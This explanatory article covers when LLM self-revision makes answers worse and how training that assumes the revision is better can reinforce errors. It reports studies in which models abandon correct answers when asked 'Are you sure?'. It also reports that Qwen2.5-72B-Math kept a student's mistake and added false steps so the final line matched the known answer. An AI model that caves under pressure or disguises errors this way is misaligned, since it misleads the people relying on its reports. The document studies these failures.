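# How often AI revisions make outputs worse, and what happens when training assumes they never do

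## Revision loops and the assumption that the last version is best

A large language model's first answer to a request is often not the best it can give. In the early 2020s, researchers began showing models their own first answers, called drafts, and asking them to list the faults (the critique) and then write a new version (the revision). The model that writes the revision is called the reviser, and it may be a different model from the one that wrote the draft. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of self-correction in small and medium-sized models, describes the practice as a standard way of getting answers from models and as a building block of methods in which models train on their own output.

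The second of these uses carries the larger risk. Good training text is expensive when people write it, while a revision loop produces two versions of an answer with only a few model calls. Many training recipes assume the later version is better without comparing the two. But a reviser can replace a correct sum with a wrong one, or a useful reply with a vague one, and the worse version then enters the training data as an improvement. How often does this happen, and how much does each failure harm the model that trains on it?

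### The loop, step by step

The classic version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. The models they used (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) are long out of date, but the procedure is still a good one to learn from:

1. The model receives the task and writes a draft, $y_0$.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, with an instruction to criticise, and writes a critique. Worked examples in the prompt show what a useful critique looks like: it points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change.
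3. A stopping rule applies. Either the loop has run a fixed number of rounds, or the critique contains a signal, such as a high enough score, that the answer needs no more work.
4. If the loop goes on, the model receives the task again, together with every earlier draft and critique, and writes a revision, $y_1$. Step 2 then repeats with $y_1$ in the place of the draft.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds of revision. In one of their examples, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The critique is that this is slow and that the program should use the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revision does. The revision is clearly better because it gets the same answer with less computation.

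The loop never compares $y_1$ with $y_0$, though, so its only protection for a good draft is the stopping rule, which applies before the rewrite and depends on the critique being right. Recent critique prompts are more careful about this. Under the prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the critic must assume neither that the answer is correct nor that it is wrong, flag only errors it can demonstrate, and write "No errors found" if there are none. A good draft can then leave the loop unchanged, but once the critic flags a fault, real or imagined, the prompt does not prevent a worse rewrite from replacing the draft.

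The Self-Refine loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to speeding up code. In mathematics, however, it barely changed the share of problems solved, which rose from 74.8% to 75.0% for ChatGPT and from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the critiques, since in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

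### Intrinsic and informed revision

A revision is intrinsic when the model gets no new evidence between the draft and the rewrite, such as test results, retrieved facts, or the correct answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term in this sense, and the Self-Refine loop fits it. An informed revision uses outside information or help. For example, running the code can show which test failed, a search engine can supply a missing date, and a stronger model can take over the critique and the rewriting.

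In one variant of the Self-Refine experiments, Madaan and colleagues used an oracle, meaning a check against the known correct answer, to decide whether the model should revise. GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, whereas ordinary self-revision had not improved it. But the oracle sends only wrong answers for revision, so this setup cannot make a correct answer wrong. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class such experiments as unrealistic, because a user who already had the correct answer would not need the model. A developer building training data, however, can use the answer keys that come with many mathematics problems.

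In another variant, the weak model Vicuna-13B wrote the drafts, and ChatGPT criticised and rewrote them. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT solved about 75% of the same problems on its own, so its revisions were far less accurate than the answers it wrote from scratch.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only critiques they were prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks that suit the method unusually well, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. Revision did work when models had reliable outside feedback or when developers had trained them for it on large amounts of data. The survey is now more than two years old, and Zhang's results on 29 newer open-weight models are more mixed. Revision without outside feedback produced some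 large gains but also many net losses.

### What a revision can do to an answer

When an answer is either right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes. The table gives Zhang's counts for two models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Draft | Revision | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,767 | 2,762 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 159 |
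| Wrong | Right | 96 | 122 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 367 | 227 |

Revision changes overall accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong (a harmful revision) or a wrong answer right (a helpful one). Olmo made 96 helpful revisions and 40 harmful ones, a net improvement of 1.7 percentage points. Llama made more helpful revisions than Olmo, 122, but also made 159 harmful ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The net change alone doesn't show Olmo's 40 harmful revisions or Llama's 122 helpful ones, so researchers also measure the harm rate (the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong) and the recovery rate (the share of wrong drafts that it makes right).

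Most revisions in the table left the answer as right or as wrong as before, including 3,134 of Olmo's 3,270. A training recipe that assumes revisions improve answers will count all of these as improvements too.

A poem, a summary or a refusal has no answer key, so a revision can only be judged better, worse, or no different. In blind comparisons on 150 examples per task, Madaan and colleagues themselves judged the revision loop's output against what the same model wrote without the loop.

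| Task | Revised output better | Direct output better | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Inventing acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| Replying in a dialogue | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |

The paper rightly presents these as good results for the loop. But on two of the three tasks, the judges, who had built the method, still preferred the unrevised text about one time in five.

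### How models learn from examples and from preferences

Revisions enter training by two main routes, and a bad one does different damage in each.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. Suppose the next word in the target is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25. The loss on that word is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss doesn't depend on whether "Paris" is correct, so the model learns to reproduce the target even when it is wrong.

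Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so even labels from a real comparison contain a lot of noise.

From such pairs a developer can train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

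$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of a response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so if a revision scores 2 and its draft scores 1, the revision has a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

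Training the reward model $r$ lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the revision scores 2, the draft scores 1, and the revision is marked as chosen, the loss is 0.31. If the draft is marked as chosen instead, the loss on the same scores is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. A second stage uses the trained reward model to steer the language model towards high-scoring responses.

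Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can play the part of the reward. For one pair the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)$$

and training averages it over the dataset. Here $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ when it sees the prompt, and $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training began. The score $s(y)$ is positive for a response that has become more likely since then and negative for one that has become less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the model to that copy.

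With $\beta = 1$, both scores start at 0 because the two models are identical, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the scores become 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.39, $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The update from each pair is larger the more the model's current ordering disagrees with the label. The label is the only part of the formula that bears on quality, and it alone determines which response becomes more likely relative to the other.

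A preference label can be correct even when both responses are worse than what the model usually writes. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose usual answers deserve 9 out of 10 and a dataset in which the chosen responses deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6. Every label is correct, but the model may still get worse if training makes the 8s more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that DPO can lower the probability of both responses, as long as that of the rejected one falls further.

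DPO takes little compute and is widely used. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of more than 100,000 preference pairs for a recent small model. DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every training prompt (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers), and revision loops are an obvious way to get these pairs.

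### Where the assumption enters

Assuming the last version is best does the least harm when nobody trains on the output, because each failure then produces only one bad answer. Self-Refine, for example, runs its loop for several rounds and returns the last version by default. Madaan and colleagues print one run in which the model invented acronyms and scored them out of 25. The four versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17, so stopping at the third would have returned a worse acronym than the second. For this task, they made an exception and kept the version with the highest score. With *BiVerify* (2026), a method for correcting mathematical answers, 288 answers that began wrong were right at some point in the process, but 27 of those were wrong again by the end.

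In imitation, the developer fine-tunes the model on the revision and discards the draft. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this with answers that a model had rewritten to remove harmful content. They introduce their worked example, a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, with "If all works as expected". When a revision is worse than its draft, the model learns to write the worse answer directly, without a critique or revision step. Because the draft never appears in the training data, the model does not learn that the draft was bad.

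Preference training on revisions uses the draft as the rejected response. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) gives an open recipe that builds 21,300 preference rows by marking the revision as chosen and the initial response as rejected. The same post shows a case in which the critique failed to notice that a response broke the rules. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also treat the draft as the rejected response by design, and use a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to rewrite the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their example, the draft miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects this to three.

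They have a good reason for wanting revisions. Two answers written separately differ in many ways unrelated to quality, whereas a light revision keeps most of the draft, which makes the improvement easier to isolate in training. By their measure, the two sides of a revision pair shared 43% of their vocabulary, compared with 39% when a judge (a model asked to say which of two responses is better) picked between two answers from the same model, and 18% when the answers came from other models. But this only helps if the revision is better than the draft, because training on a worse revision reinforces the harmful change just as clearly.

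A label that marks the revision as chosen without comparing it with the draft is an assumed label. Developers also use assumed labels outside revision. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, so the label records where a response came from. That assumption is probably safe for most pairs because the models differ so much in size. A draft and its revision are much closer in quality, often because the same model wrote both, and the Olmo and Llama counts on BoolQ show how easily the revision can be worse.

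Developers can check whether a revision is better than the draft instead of assuming it is. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a loop that also marks revisions as chosen and drafts as rejected for DPO, but keeps a pair only if a direct comparison finds the revision better. This requires one extra judgement per pair, and the pairs are as reliable as the judge.

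## Why revising can damage a good answer

Revision can make a correct answer wrong in two ways. The critique may report a fault that does not exist, or the rewrite may damage a sound part of the answer while fixing another. Each round carries both risks.

### Criticising what was right

False criticism appears to be the larger problem. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave college-level problems from materials science textbooks to five "non-thinking" models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These models answer without the long preliminary reasoning that reasoning models write. One round of critique and revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, lowering accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

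In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the critique had reported a problem that did not exist. One question in the set asks how strong a spring steel must be, and the answer is √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000), or 926 megapascals. A reviser that accepted a mistaken objection to the factor of 2 would get 655. Critics of computer code also invent bugs, and critiques in Constitutional AI often overstated the harm in an answer.

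The critics in *MatSciBench* also missed real faults. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model repeated it in 56.1% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in 28.1%.

Revision did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell by 2.6%, compared with 1.8% on medium questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Most drafts on easy questions are right, so revision has many answers to spoil and few to repair. If $a_0$ is the accuracy of the drafts, $h$ the harm rate and $r$ the recovery rate, the accuracy after revision is

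$$a_1 = a_0(1-h) + (1-a_0)\,r$$

Revision helps only if $(1-a_0)\,r$ is larger than $a_0 h$, where $a_0$ is the model's initial accuracy, $r$ is its recovery rate, and $h$ is its harm rate. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its recovery rate must be more than nine times its harm rate for revision to help.

### Finding a mistake and fixing one

Useful revision requires finding a mistake and then fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first faulty step in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model they tested, identified that step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. People with no special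 training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

In the repair test, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake. The model kept the steps before it, generated a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers and broke between 0% and 11% of the right ones. Right answers could break because some solutions had reached them despite a faulty step. Random locations gave much worse results. In a bracket-matching puzzle, the model given random locations corrected 5.2% of wrong answers and broke 15.9% of right ones.

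Revision can lower accuracy even with a perfect critic. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, a model told the true location of its mistake had a recovery rate of 43.9% and a harm rate of 6.7%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with those rates would rise from 50% accuracy to 68.6%, but fall from 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the break-even starting accuracy is about 87%. This figure is rough because the harm rate comes from only 3 broken answers out of 45.

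More careful checking can also backfire. Tyen and colleagues asked models for one verdict on the whole solution, then for a verdict on every step, and then for a written argument about every step. As checking increased, the models became much worse at recognising solutions without mistakes, probably because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a critic wrongly flags a sound step 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

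Later models were not much better at finding mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The best model found the first faulty step in 54.9% of the school-level solutions and 42.5% of the harder ones. Showing it a correct solution as well raised these figures only to 64.1% and 49.7%. Whether a model could solve a problem had little bearing on whether it could find the error.

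Evidence is weaker for the idea that models can fix a mistake when given its location. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of the answers it was told were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also flagged the most suspicious words. Tyen and colleagues may have set an easier task, because their method removed the faulty step and everything after it, whereas a model normally revises with the whole faulty answer in its prompt.

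A model's own guess about where its error is can be worse than no hint. In a small test on 500 school mathematics problems, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its wrong answers without a hint but only 15.5% when it first named the faulty step. Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but it had made only 30 errors, so the increase is only three more corrections.

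Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it corrected almost three times as many when asked to check and revise them. Models seem to correct many answers by solving the problem again, without first diagnosing what went wrong. Solving the problem again can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if the model hasn't wrongly criticised the right answer.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which Self-Refine, their critique-and-revise loop, had failed to improve the draft. The critique misidentified where the error was in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser misapplied a good critique in only 6%. The sample is small and includes revisions that failed to help without doing harm, but it suggests that locating an error is not enough if the critic recommends the wrong fix.

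In 33% of the 35 successful cases, the revision fixed the problem even though the critique was partly wrong. Reading the critiques alone would therefore give a poor estimate of how many revisions are harmful.

### What a rewrite changes

Even an accurate critique can lead to a worse answer, because a language model usually rewrites the whole answer rather than editing only the part that was criticized. Nothing in the basic process forces it to copy the rest unchanged, so it can drop a condition, round a number differently or make a new mistake in a calculation that was right before.

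Such changes appear in the remaining 30% of the damage in *MatSciBench*. Overcorrected rounding or precision accounted for 8.7% of all the right answers that became wrong, new calculation errors for 6.9%, confused knowledge for 6.0%, invented constraints for 5.4%, and errors in extracting the final answer for 3.3%. Some of these changes probably also began with a bad critique, so the split between critique and rewrite is approximate.

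A rewrite can also hide the original error without fixing it. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models a student's wrong solution and a correct one, and asked them to revise the student's work, making only the necessary changes. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often kept the student's first mistake and added false steps later so that the final line matched the known answer. In the paper's example, the model could do the mishandled step correctly when it solved the problem on its own. This revision would pass a check of the final answer, and a model trained on it would learn from the false steps.

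*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes similar damage in a simulated household, where a model completes tasks by typing commands. In one task, the model successfully put two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to save effort by picking up both together and failed because the simulation did not allow this. In another case, the model used the correct form of a command on its first attempt but later stopped using it because feedback and earlier actions had made the prompt so long.

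### Drift over several rounds

An answer can gradually move away from the question over repeated revisions. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in free-response and multiple-choice form, with five rounds of revision, and counted how often answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

In free writing, many early changes helped, but harmful changes became more common in later rounds. Few multiple-choice answers changed in either direction. Rahmani and colleagues explain that a free-form answer can take on new claims in every round, which the next round then builds on, while a multiple-choice answer can only move between fixed options. This limit protects right answers but also leaves most wrong ones in place.

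The accuracy figures show a less clear pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TinyTruthfulQA, a short test of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, with the plainest prompt. Round 0 is the draft.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, free writing | 81.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 61.1 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
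| Average of six models, free writing | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Average of six models, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

On average, the six models' free-form answers ended slightly less accurate than they began, with no early gain and no late collapse. Qwen2.5-3B lost 12.7 points, three quarters of them in the first round. One question is worth about a point for a single model, and another model judged the free-form answers, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer who assumed the fifth version was better would have gained no accuracy on these answers. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by about four points.

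### Why models abandon right answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also looked for the causes of these changes inside the models. They asked the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o changed 11.3% of its right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.8%. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. The harm rate calculated from Olmo-3.1-32B's counts on the same question set was only 1.4%, though the setup was different.

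The tuned lens is a tool that estimates which answer a language model favours at each of its layers, before it has finished computing its output. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used it to show that the Llama models' internal answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during revision, compared with 8.3% when they first answered. They then replaced the prompt "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." In Llama-3-8B, confidence in the right answer followed almost the same path through the layers under both prompts, so a question that a person would read as neutral had much the same effect as telling the model it was mistaken.

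In a further experiment, researchers measured which part of the conversation most influenced the final answer by removing one part at a time and recording how much the answer's probability changed. The request to reconsider was most often the strongest influence when a model abandoned a right answer, while the original question had more influence when the model kept it.

This suggested a simple remedy, repeating the question after the request. Doing so cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 11.3% to 6.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 58.8% to 52.8%. Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers took a few conversations in which a model had abandoned a right answer and changed the ending so that the model kept it. Training on ten such examples for the GPT models, and four for Llama, brought the harm rate on these questions to zero. The models still changed some answers, and GPT-4o's accuracy was now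 4.1 points higher after revision than before it. This supports the researchers' view that much of the harm comes from a habit of changing answers when asked to reconsider, rather than from missing knowledge.

Multiple-choice answers stayed stable in the 2025 experiments by Rahmani and colleagues, which fits this account. Their prompt restated the question in every round and asked the model to review its earlier responses, without asking whether it was sure. However, they used different models and questions, and did not test whether the wording kept the answers stable.

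### When revision works

Kamoi and colleagues also identify the critique as the main weakness. Their survey found that revision works with reliable outside feedback, an answer that is easy to check, or large-scale training, each of which makes a sound critique easier to get. The common assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it held only for certain tasks.

Some of those tasks have answers that are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, so checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic. In a list of politicians born in New York, a model can check each name separately. A proof or an essay can seldom be checked in separate pieces, because one part may depend on all the others.

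Many of the surveyed methods that trained a model to criticise and revise used more than 100,000 examples, often with feedback written by people or a stronger model.

Kamoi and colleagues also warn that some reported gains from revision came from weak drafts. In Self-Refine, some of the prompts for the first draft contained wrong instructions or unsuitable examples, while the revision prompts were sound. Part of the improvement may have come from giving the model a proper description of the task. Such a revision may well be better than its draft, which matters to a developer making preference pairs, but it does not show that the model can improve its best work.

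Reasoning models meet the training condition. OpenAI trained o1, an early example, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The survey notes that this training taught o1 to recognise its mistakes and try other approaches. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the task and the setup. A reasoning model that can run code gets reliable feedback on whether a program passes its tests, but it gets no comparable feedback when it rewrites a poem or advice.

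The training alone did not stop o1 from abandoning right answers. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues asked the early versions whether they were sure, o1-preview abandoned 13.2% of its right answers on BoolQ and o1-mini abandoned 15.6%, both slightly more than GPT-4o. In the household simulation, o1-mini completed 13 of 134 tasks at first, then failed 12 of those 13 after reviewing its work. These models date from 2024, and the reasoning models of 2026 may abandon right answers much less often, but a developer would need to measure that before treating their revisions as improvements.

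## How often revision turns right answers wrong

Whether revision pays depends on the harm rate, H, the recovery rate, R, and the accuracy of the drafts, A. Revision gains (1 − A)R by repairing wrong drafts and loses AH by spoiling right ones, so

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)R - AH$$

The change is zero when A = R/(R + H). Below that starting accuracy revision helps, and above it revision hurts.

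A strong model can therefore lose accuracy through revision even if it rarely turns a right answer wrong. Zhang gives full counts for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model got 1,220 right at first. Revision then fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers and broke 31 of the right ones, so R was 27.3% and H was 2.5%. At those rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 91.5%. The model started at 92.5% and fell to 92.2%. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 60% would have gained 9.4 points.

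The arithmetic holds for any model, even though this run's net loss of four answers could easily be chance. The run also cut off the model's reasoning at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), a limit that about half the drafts reached.

### The 2023 experiments

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They ran the procedure with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of right answers on these two tests and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

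| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, draft | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds, no key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, draft | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, two rounds, no key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, with answer key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

As in the oracle variant of Self-Refine, the key protected right answers from revision. Without it, every score in the table fell.

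The accuracies that Huang and colleagues published for each round give a lower bound on the harm rate, H. If accuracy falls, the share of answers that went from right to wrong must be at least as large as the fall, so H is at least the fall divided by the initial accuracy, A. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, so at least 49.7% of its right answers became wrong. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant, and the prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer".

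More neutral prompts reduced the loss of accuracy on GSM8K but did not eliminate it. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when it was asked to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect, and to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points in its first round under three different prompts, but the test had only 200 questions, so a half-point change represents one answer.

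Huang and colleagues also found a case where an apparent gain came from a badly written first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the critique prompt made clear that the text had to include all of them. In the original experiment, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

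Extra model calls can also improve accuracy without any revision. One round of critique and revision takes three calls. With the same number of calls, taking the majority of three answers to each GSM8K question raised the accuracy of an older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Twenty-nine open-weight models

These models are obsolete, and results from three years later are less uniform. In September 2026 Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. The models had up to 123 billion parameters. Corr2Cause is a set of 2,246 yes-or-no questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Zhang did not run every model on every test, which left 82 combinations of model and test.

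Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one percentage point. But the largest gain there was only 1.7 points, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.5 and Phi-4-reasoning lost 9.5. Devstral-2, the largest model in the study, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, so revision must have turned at least 66% of its right answers wrong.

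For six of the combinations, including the two on BoolQ shown earlier, Zhang reports how many right answers became wrong ("broken") and how many wrong answers became right ("repaired").

| Model and test | A | Broken | Repaired | H | R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 40 | 96 | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 159 | 122 | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
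| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 44 | 381 | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 44 | 130 | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 50 | 301 | 3.3% | 40.1% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 49 | 213 | 3.4% | 26.5% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, 35.0%, and the smaller one turned right answers wrong at more than three times the rate of the larger one. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model had few right answers to lose. It began with 230 right out of 1,319, compared with 2,921 out of 3,270 for the larger model.

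The gains on Corr2Cause may not all come from better reasoning. Three models scored exactly 84.77% on it before revising, probably because each gave the same answer to every question and about 85% of the questions have that answer. If so, a model can improve its score a good deal just by giving the more common answer more often. That may explain part of the largest gain on this test, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%.

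Zhang also tested how much the instruction matters. Eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five instructions, so differences in the results could not come from the first answers. The neutral instruction told the model to check its answer quickly and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two pressed it to switch.

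All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful revisions than helpful ones. Oddly, the instructions to keep the answer did worse than the neutral one, even though a model that followed them perfectly would change nothing and lose no accuracy. Zhang does not explain this, and gives no margins of error for the averages, so the order of the milder instructions may not mean much. The loss under the neutral instruction is more informative, because that wording was already cautious.

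### Where a second look helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, reports nearly the opposite. Taken together, its five models scored significantly higher after revision on every benchmark. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model.

The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false" and must choose values for the variables that make every clause true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only means going through the clauses one at a time. Revision turned at most 2.1% of any model's SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles.

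Those percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model got wrong at first. Dividing them by the starting accuracy gives the harm rate, which differs much more between tasks. The table compares SAT with 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT: A | H | R | HLE: A | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 9.5% | 63% | 10% |
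| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 11.0% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 1% | 68% | 13.5% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 1% | 58% | 16.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 34.2% | 27% | 16% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 22 of 200 questions right. Revision turned 17 of those answers wrong and 22 of the 178 wrong answers right, so accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. On SAT, the same model turned no right answers wrong, and revision helped even though its accuracy was already high.

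The researchers also looked for this pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score its 23 kinds of puzzle by how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the puzzle takes. The average gain from revision rose with both scores, with rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, and film recommendations lost 4.3.

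Revision slightly lowered the scores of Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. In the word game Codenames, where the player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The model seems to have treated the request to review a clue as a request for a new one.

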